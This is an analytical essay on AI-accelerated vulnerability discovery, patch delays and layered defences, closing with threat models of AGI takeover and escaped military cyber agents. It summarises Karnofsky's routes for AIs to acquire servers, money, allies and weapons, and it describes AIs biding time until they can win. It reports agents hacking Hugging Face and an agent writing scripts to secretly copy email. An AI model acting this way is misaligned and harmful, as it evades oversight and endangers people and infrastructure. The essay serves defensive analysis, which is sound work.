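In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits gathered over 14 years, a collection of a kind outsiders almost never see. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the public learned of the underlying flaws. About a quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Nothing about a flaw predicted how long it would last. The Intercept (2017) noted that severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to be fixed quickly.

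Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. Among 2,679 mostly serious flaws, they found 340 (12.7%) that at least two parties had reported independently. The paper's first version gave higher figures for Chrome and Firefox. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome turned out to be the same flaw reported twice by Google's own fuzzing system or by one person.

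The two studies measured different things. People who sell exploits look for flaws that others will miss, while people hunting for rewards may be content with the first flaws they find. Herr and colleagues could also count a second report only if it arrived before the patch became public, because few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. Their records are incomplete too. Heartbleed, a serious flaw, was in OpenSSL for three years before two groups found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

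Neither study could count the attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, so the true rates are probably higher than the measured ones, though nobody knows by how much. Anderson argued that a government might stay silent because an American agency that reports a Windows flaw protects 250 million Americans but loses a way to spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

Taken at face value, these rates weaken the case for reporting every flaw. If *p* is 12.7%, Rescorla's inequality holds only if secret attacks do about seven times as much damage as public ones. At RAND's 5.7%, they would have to do more than 16 times as much. But these rates cover a limited period, and the chance that somebody else finds a flaw rises the longer it stays in the code.

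For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year of the original report came in the first month. A vendor that takes a month to fix a flaw is therefore too late to prevent most of them. In the same data, Herr and colleagues counted cases where an outsider and Google's fuzzing system found the same flaw, and argued that attackers are more likely to have a tool if it is widely available. AI models may increase rediscovery for the same reason.

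### Project Glasswing

The largest test of the practical advice began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company began extending the project to about 150 more organisations in June.

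Public records show a similar jump. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May.

Some of that increase probably came from more spending. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had its own programme. If spending on the search also rose 3.6-fold, the number of flaws found per dollar did not increase. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves people a lot of checking. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

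It makes little difference to the organisations that fixed their software whether a better model or a bigger budget found the flaws, but it does affect how urgent the repairs were. If older models could have found most of these flaws, attackers who had been using those models for months could have found them too.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla's results are among the best that defenders have had. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it didn't uncover any entirely new class of flaw. In terms of Anderson's model, Mozilla was removing flaws that people already knew how to find but hadn't had time to look for.

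The result was very different for curl, the data-transfer tool, whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. The model produced five reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms, while Epoch AI counts four false alarms. The vulnerability was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

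Epoch AI suggests that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Even if that is true, curl could still have had other flaws. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported in the summer that the project had recently disclosed 18 vulnerabilities, including six found by AISLE and one found by Mythos Preview.

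This is some of the little evidence from 2026 on how often AI systems find the same flaws. If every capable system found the same ones, Mythos Preview should have found most of the 18. In OpenSSL's April release, AISLE and Anthropic overlapped on one flaw of five. These numbers are very small, and they don't show how hard each company searched or which version of the code it examined. They also compare different systems, so they are weak evidence about how much two people running the same system would overlap. Still, they fit Anderson's picture of testers who find different bugs better than the hope that one thorough AI scan will find whatever an attacker could.

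Garrity found another kind of overlap in Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has found. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Others may have found more of these flaws without patching them, and the number of overlaps is likely to grow while findings wait in a queue.

### From a finding to a patch

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and in open-source software the repair often falls to a volunteer. When Mythos Preview reports a flaw in an open-source project, Anthropic or an outside security firm tries to reproduce it, reassesses its severity, checks that nobody has already fixed it, and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then design, test and release a patch. The office building's lock manufacturer would have to do much the same with the expiry check, even though the repair might be one line of code.

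By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%).

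Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent, and its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also already overloaded, partly because other people had been sending them worthless AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

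Later counts aren't much better. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 disclosed flaws of every severity, or about 6%. By around the start of September, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 fixes, according to Garrity, whose company, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities. He points out that this is only 0.8% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 2,500 findings that had reached a maintainer, of which 202 is about 8%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures.

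By then, the 90-day period had ended for everything Anthropic had reported before June, so it was harder to attribute the delay to unexpired deadlines. The ledger lists 202 fixes over five months, or about 40 a month. At that rate, with no new reports, maintainers would need more than four years to deal with the 2,096 reported flaws still waiting, or about two years using Anthropic's higher count of fixes. Anderson joked in 2001 that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start blocking his messages.

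Maintainers also have to decide which reports deserve their time. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. If a maintainer can't trust the label, she has to read every report. Severity labels can also hide dangerous combinations of minor flaws. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview linked low-severity bugs into serious exploits, which helped them choose which minor bugs to fix. This partly solves the problem of the twenty harmless flaws, at least for chains short enough for the model to find.

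Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Mozilla could fix its 271 flaws because it has paid engineers who know Firefox. So the advice to search now suits a company with its own programmers much better than a library that two volunteers maintain in their spare time, even if the library is widely used. Paying the library's maintainers may prevent more break-ins than scanning the code again.

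### From a patch to a safe machine

A released patch still has to reach the machines that need it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but the fix protects a device only after the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs it.

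The wait for a patch depends heavily on the type of device. A RAND study of cyber weapons found that minor software updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as factories. If a patch takes two weeks to write and goes out with the next regular update, it reaches a phone about 24 days after the report on average, and a control system after about 103 days. Checking the report would add to these times, as would any delay by the owner in installing the update.

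Updates impose costs on attackers too. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost a military programme between $125 million and $375 million over five years. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how long the underlying flaws would last. An attacker whose exploits stop working every few months has to keep paying for new ones. But AI may make replacements much cheaper. And a criminal who attacks people who are slow to update doesn't need a zero-day.

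### How a patch reveals the flaw

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. When the lock manufacturer releases a new version of the door program, anyone can compare it with the old one, see that it now rejects passes with no expiry date, and infer that the old version accepts them. The comparison is even easier for open-source software, because the fix usually appears in the public code before most users can install it.

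*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) raises the possibility that attackers would never have found some of the flaws that defenders fix. Patching such a flaw prevents no attacks and may cause some by drawing attention to it. Nobody can tell in advance which flaws attackers would never find, and there are probably fewer of them as AI makes searching easier.

AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack. In RAND's data, the median time to develop an exploit for a known flaw was 22 days, while Anthropic's engineers got one from Mythos Preview overnight. ExploitBench supplies the patch along with the vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on it. This suggests that anyone who has a model that good, and can get it to comply, can now use a browser patch to work out how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it.

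An older study by Browne and colleagues, which Rescorla cites, found that the total number of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. If attacks follow that pattern, a tenth of those in the first 100 days happen on the first day, and someone who installs a patch after 25 days has already been exposed to half of them. Faster exploit development would probably move even more attacks into the first few days.

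Vendors could keep the details secret for longer, but then they would have less reason to hurry. Ozment describes a model by Arora and colleagues in which the best policy is to keep a flaw secret for a limited time and then publish it. A deadline makes the vendor work faster than it would like to. The usual deadline today is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Those 45 days are meant to give users time to update before the full description is published, but they offer less protection if an AI model can work out the flaw from the patch.

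AI therefore affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. It increases *p*, because attackers are more likely to find the flaw themselves, and it may increase *S*, because one group can secretly attack many targets at once. Both changes strengthen the case for reporting and fixing flaws. But AI also increases *P* wherever people are slow to update, which weakens it. For a browser that updates itself within days, searching for flaws and fixing them is very probably worthwhile. For a factory controller that gets two updates a year, a published fix could do more harm than good for several months, unless the owner can protect the controller some other way.

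### Removing a whole class of flaws

Anderson saw two better ways out of the problem he had described. One was to find a single fix for many bugs. If half of Windows' security flaws let an attacker overflow a particular area of memory, a new compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) might remove them all.

In his model, that would halve the number of flaws Paddy can expect to find. Brian would need to search for about 693 million hours to achieve the same result, and would then have to repair half a million bugs one by one. The new compiler also removes flaws that nobody has found, including any that only a much more capable attacker could find. This matters because the independence claim is weak for flaws that today's searchers can't find.

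Memory-safe programming languages apply the same idea more broadly. In an older language such as C, a program with room for 20 characters can accept 30 and write the extra ten over something else in memory. A memory-safe language either rejects such code before it runs or stops the program when it tries to write outside its space. This removes much of what attackers use to build the weird machines that Dullien describes. An attack that would have taken over a computer may then only crash a program.

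Rewriting the door program in a memory-safe language wouldn't remove its flaw, because skipping the expiry check doesn't misuse memory. Rewriting old software is also slow and can introduce new mistakes of this kind. Most memory-safe languages let programmers switch the protection off for small sections of code, which attackers would then examine closely.

Formal proof can deal with some of these remaining flaws. A programmer writes down a rule mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that the program obeys it for every possible input. If the rule is "the door opens only for a pass with an expiry date that is today or later", no proof will succeed until she repairs the expiry check. But if she writes "a pass with a date in the past does not open the door", the faulty program obeys the rule, because an undated pass has no date in the past. The proof would then be valid even though an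 undated pass would still open the door.

Proofs are also practical only for fairly small programs. Anderson's other suggestion was to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all its bugs. If a few thousand lines of code control who can open a door, and nothing in the other million lines can override them, defenders can concentrate their search and proofs on those few thousand. He didn't expect software companies to do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers of other programs, whom the companies wanted to attract. AI could weaken that objection by taking over some of the tedious rewriting and proof-writing, but people would still have to decide what rules the code should enforce.

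### Defences that don't depend on a patch

Attackers would have many ways to break into systems even if the code were perfect. Axios, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says that only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved exploiting a vulnerability in a system. If that figure is right, such a company could fix every flaw in its software in time and still face about three-quarters of the attacks. A scan of the source code may also miss the weak passwords and exposed credentials behind many of the accidental breaches of 2026.

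Anthropic recommends measures that help whether or not a patch arrives in time, including stricter default settings, a second login step in addition to the password, and detailed logs that let defenders notice an intruder. For the factory controller that gets two updates a year, the most useful measure may be to disconnect it from any network it doesn't need, so an attacker with a working exploit has no way to deliver it.

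If an attacker has to get past three independent layers of defence and has a 10% chance at each, he succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Brian could miss the flaw in the first layer and still keep Paddy away from the list of informers. But the calculation assumes that no single discovery defeats several layers at once. If one program controls the office building's door lock, filing cabinet lock and alarm, a thief who takes over that program can defeat all three.

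## What the argument implies for the risk from AGI

Layered defences that keep out thieves would also obstruct an AI that had turned against its owners. Defenders could therefore prepare for AGI by using today's AI to find flaws and fixing as many as they can, so that a future AGI has few ways in. Whether this can work depends on the order of three events: people becoming able to use AI to exploit well-defended systems, defenders fixing most of the flaws within reach, and AGI arriving.

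### Hacking, fixing and AGI in different orders

Suppose the average organisation has ten flaws that the first such hacking AI could exploit, and defenders halve that number every six months from the day the AI appears. After three years, an average of 10/64 of a flaw, or about 0.16, remains per organisation. If the remaining flaws are scattered at random, about 14% of organisations (1 − e^(−10/64)) still have at least one.

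| When hacking ability arrives | Usable flaws per organisation when AGI arrives | Organisations with a way in |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before AGI | 0.16 | 14% |
| One year before AGI | 2.5 | 92% |
| At the same time as AGI | 10 | almost all |
| Three years before, but AGI can exploit two further flaws | 2.16 | 88% |

If AI can hack well before AGI arrives, and defenders fix flaws as fast as it finds them, most systems will be hardened by the time AGI exists. If the ability comes only with AGI, defenders will have no time to use it beforehand. They would have to rely on fuzzers, human experts and defences that work even when nobody has found the flaw.

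In the last row, defenders have removed about 82% of the flaws that the AGI could have used, but 88% of organisations still have a way in, because an attacker needs only one. More searching with the earlier AI wouldn't find the rest, but memory-safe languages or disconnected networks might block them. If such measures cut the further flaws from 2 to 0.2 per organisation, the share of organisations with a way in would fall to 30%.

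These figures assume much faster repairs than open-source software has had. Maintainers fixed about 8% of the flaws reported to them in the first five months of Project Glasswing. At that pace, halving the number of flaws takes about three and a half years, and a three-year head start leaves more than 99% of organisations with a way in.

It is hard to say how much time defenders have. By July 2026, AI agents could break into Hugging Face, though it took hundreds of them. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI had reached AGI by September, AGI came at most a few months after the break-in. If Demis Hassabis is right that it will arrive in 2028 or 2029, the gap is roughly two to three years. But AGI is only a stand-in for what defenders should worry about, an AI system both able and inclined to attack on a large scale. Such a system could still be years away even if Brockman is right.

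Dangerous hacking ability can arrive before AGI even if the same improvements lead to both, because it requires less improvement. The time between them then depends on how fast AI improves. If AGI requires 30 more points on some index than dangerous hacking does, defenders have two years when models gain 15 points a year and six months when they gain 60.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts this kind of acceleration. The group, which forecasts very rapid progress, expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years. The acceleration would also speed up defenders' searches for vulnerabilities, but it would help less at a factory whose controller gets only two updates a year.

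### The same defences against people and machines

The AI Futures Project was replying to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They think much the same defences will work against attacks by people and by misaligned AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a deceptive email. The model receives only a request for a persuasive message, which could be for marketing or fraud, because the rest of the plan is in the attacker's own software. Training the model to refuse will therefore either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and secure operating systems work better, and they don't depend on who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these defences would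 also protect people from a misaligned AI.

They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would get far, because an organisation would try it on minor work before trusting it with anything important. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, though research might settle the question.

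The breaches of 2026 complicate this part of the argument because nobody had trusted the agents that attacked Hugging Face with important decisions. The agents were still being tested, and the tests themselves put an outside company at risk. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that governments concentrate on testing models before release and overlook how companies use unreleased ones internally. She suggests running the same tests regularly on the best model inside each company, perhaps every quarter.

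Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with nuclear weapons. A government can control enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, so they think restrictions can keep dangerous abilities from spreading for a few months at most. If defenders halve the number of flaws every six months, a four-month delay is useful, but it lets them remove only about 37% of the flaws.

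Restrictions can also hurt defenders. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face couldn't use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic against its attackers and turned to Chinese ones. The US government had required the American companies to limit their models' hacking abilities before releasing them.

Kapoor and Narayanan find a hopeful precedent in fuzzers and similar tools, which for years have searched for flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, and defenders adapted without drastic government intervention. But a fuzzer doesn't choose a target or carry out the rest of an attack, so the precedent applies better to vulnerability discovery than to autonomous agents. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier changes were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also warn that schools, hospitals, power grids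 and small government agencies will be at real risk this time. Those organisations need money and staff before they can benefit from better tools.

### What a takeover would need besides hacking

Hardening computers would protect humanity from an AGI only to the extent that the AGI needs to break into them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers what AI systems would need in order to overpower everyone, leaving aside why they might try. He assumes that they coordinate against people and that each can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, so they don't have to be superintelligent.

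The AIs' main advantage is that there could be so many of them. Karnofsky uses an estimate in which training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. The computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. But people can turn off the servers that the copies run on, so the AIs would need servers out of human reach, as well as money, human allies and weapons. Most of the routes in the table are Karnofsky's.

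| What the AIs need | How hacking could help | How they could manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers safe from shutdown | Using a company's servers while appearing to work for it | Human allies rent or buy them |
| Money | Theft | Trading, or selling research |
| Human allies | Threats based on stolen information | Persuasion, payment or promises |
| Weapons | Disabling or taking over other people's equipment | Control that armed forces have already given them |

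Fixing flaws does little about the last column. It could still make a takeover much slower, since renting servers through allies, rather than hacking into them, involves more people who might reveal the plan. Karnofsky's scenario also depends heavily on the AIs coordinating with each other. If some of them helped people instead, the defenders would have large numbers of AIs too.

Even where hacking is necessary, an AGI could gain more from a few remaining flaws than a thief who wants one particular file. An AGI seeking computing power can take it from any of the 14% of organisations that can still be hacked, just as an extortionist can target any of them.

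An AGI could also attack all its targets in the same week. Suppose attackers can get into 140 of a country's 1,000 hospitals, and ten repair teams each need a week to restore one hospital. If criminals hit three hospitals a week, none has to wait for a team. If an AGI hits all 140 at once, the last ten stay down for fourteen weeks. A country that prepared only for criminals would have too few teams, even if it had fixed as many flaws as anyone could expect.

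Patches also don't keep out an AGI that a company already uses, and the AGI could ask employees for any access it lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the old security principle of least privilege, which means giving each system only the access its task requires.

Companies may not follow this principle. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users, rather than the most careful, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals were still struggling to introduce much simpler prediction tools. Asking an AI for advice isn't the same as handing it control, but the doctors' use of ChatGPT shows that people don't always wait for their institutions to finish testing.

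Another difference is that the threat of punishment may not deter an AI. A burglar may leave a weak lock alone because he fears prison, and a government may hold back because it fears retaliation. An AI has no body to imprison, and punishing one copy may mean little to the rest. The law can hold its developer responsible instead. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley called for AI companies to be liable for such damage under the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liability could make a company build a better sandbox, but it gives an AI that has already escaped no reason to stop.

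The threat of shutdown might still influence an AI that wanted to keep running. In Karnofsky's scenario, the threat makes the AIs behave well until they expect to win, so it postpones the attack. Hardening computer systems works whether or not the attacker fears punishment, so it is more important against an AI than against people.

### Whether smaller attacks would come first

Waiting for the right moment is difficult if many hostile systems are waiting separately. Suppose 100 of them each estimate how long they need to prepare. They actually need six years, and their estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The lowest of 100 such estimates averages about 2.2 years. The most overconfident system would therefore probably attack nearly four years too early and fail, and its failure would warn everyone else.

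People with smaller aims would probably act even sooner, because robbing a bank takes far less ability than conquering a country. A flawed AI with no hostile aims could also cause an alarming accident. On this view, a successful takeover is unlikely to be the first serious attack anyone sees.

The arithmetic depends on the systems making independent mistakes. A hundred copies of the same model may all make nearly the same estimate, in which case they behave more like one system. With only three independent systems, the lowest estimate averages 4.7 years, which makes an obvious failure much less likely. Systems that can communicate might also agree to wait. And if AI improves fast enough, a system capable of winning could arrive before the overconfident ones have tried.

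Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doubts people could always act on them in time. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to succeed together.

The response to the incidents of 2026 offers some evidence on this. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". Within weeks, more than 40 companies and other organisations had formed an alliance to share open security tools, though Platformer thinks the alliance was mostly a lobbying effort. Seven weeks after the attack, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, which had stayed within bounds in the company's new test.

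Politicians disagreed about what to do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the president dismissed fears of an AI takeover in mid-September, but by November his task force was discussing how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The administration had not announced any mandatory reporting. A law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to lapse in early December.

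Governments responded faster to specific flaws. When AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, American agencies told organisations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that some government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after the disclosure. Even so, the two senators in that report wrote that "our defences are not keeping pace".

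People know what to do next when a warning identifies faulty code, but not when it reveals a tendency in AI agents. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected this behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't certain.

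Smaller incidents have come first, as the argument predicts, but in the first four months they produced more discussion than binding rules. A deadlier attack might provoke a much stronger response. Relying on that would be risky, because the attack would have to be bad enough to frighten governments but not so bad that they can no longer act.

### A weapon that escapes its operators

An AI system could get hostile goals from a government rather than form them itself. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, by Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, describes how a weapon built deliberately could then cause harm by accident. A state builds an agent to attack another country's electricity, water or fuel supply, and the agent keeps running when its operators lose control of it. They could lose control during an operation, or earlier if the agent escapes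 from where the state is developing it.

Dubber and Lazar think states would be tempted to use such agents before testing them properly, because threatening a rival's infrastructure is a way to coerce it and no state wants its rival to have the weapon first. A smaller country that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the country's leadership or cuts it off from the internet. Such an agent would have to work when nobody could give it orders, and nobody could stop it then either.

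Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on minor work first. Military use undermines that expectation, though their essay explicitly excludes military AI. An army can't easily rehearse an attack on a foreign power grid under realistic conditions, and if an agent is built to do damage, harmful behaviour in tests may not look like a fault.

A rogue software agent would not run out of fuel and ammunition as a drone eventually does, and if it could copy itself to many computers, it would survive the loss of any one of them. Defenders might never know whether they had found the last copy. Dubber and Lazar accept that a large model spread across distant machines would run slowly and unreliably, but they think a well-funded state could probably solve this engineering problem within a few years. They expect such agents long before superintelligence. If they are right, infrastructure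 needs to be fixed before AGI arrives.

One objection is that an autonomous agent would be too fragile to do much harm without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks follow precise rules, which makes them easier for software to deal with than a battlefield. WannaCry and another worm, NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. A capable AI model is far larger than those worms, so defenders might notice it moving between computers. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being caught promptly. That makes it plausible that some copies of a model would escape notice, but it doesn't show that a whole network of them could keep working for long.

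A treaty would be hard to verify. A state can't prove which exploits it has without revealing them, which would let its rivals fix the flaws. Copies of a program are also much easier to hide than fissile material. In 2025, when the paper appeared, there was no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Dubber and Lazar believe in resilience, but they call preventing proliferation the first line of defence. They want states to keep such agents away from proxy groups, and researchers to weigh the risks before publishing models that can carry out attacks on their own. This disagreement matters most for flaws that nobody can fix in time. Wider access to AI helps defenders find flaws, but it doesn't help them recall a weapon that has escaped. Against such a weapon, both pairs would want infrastructure that can survive an attack, such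 as a water plant that its staff can run by hand.
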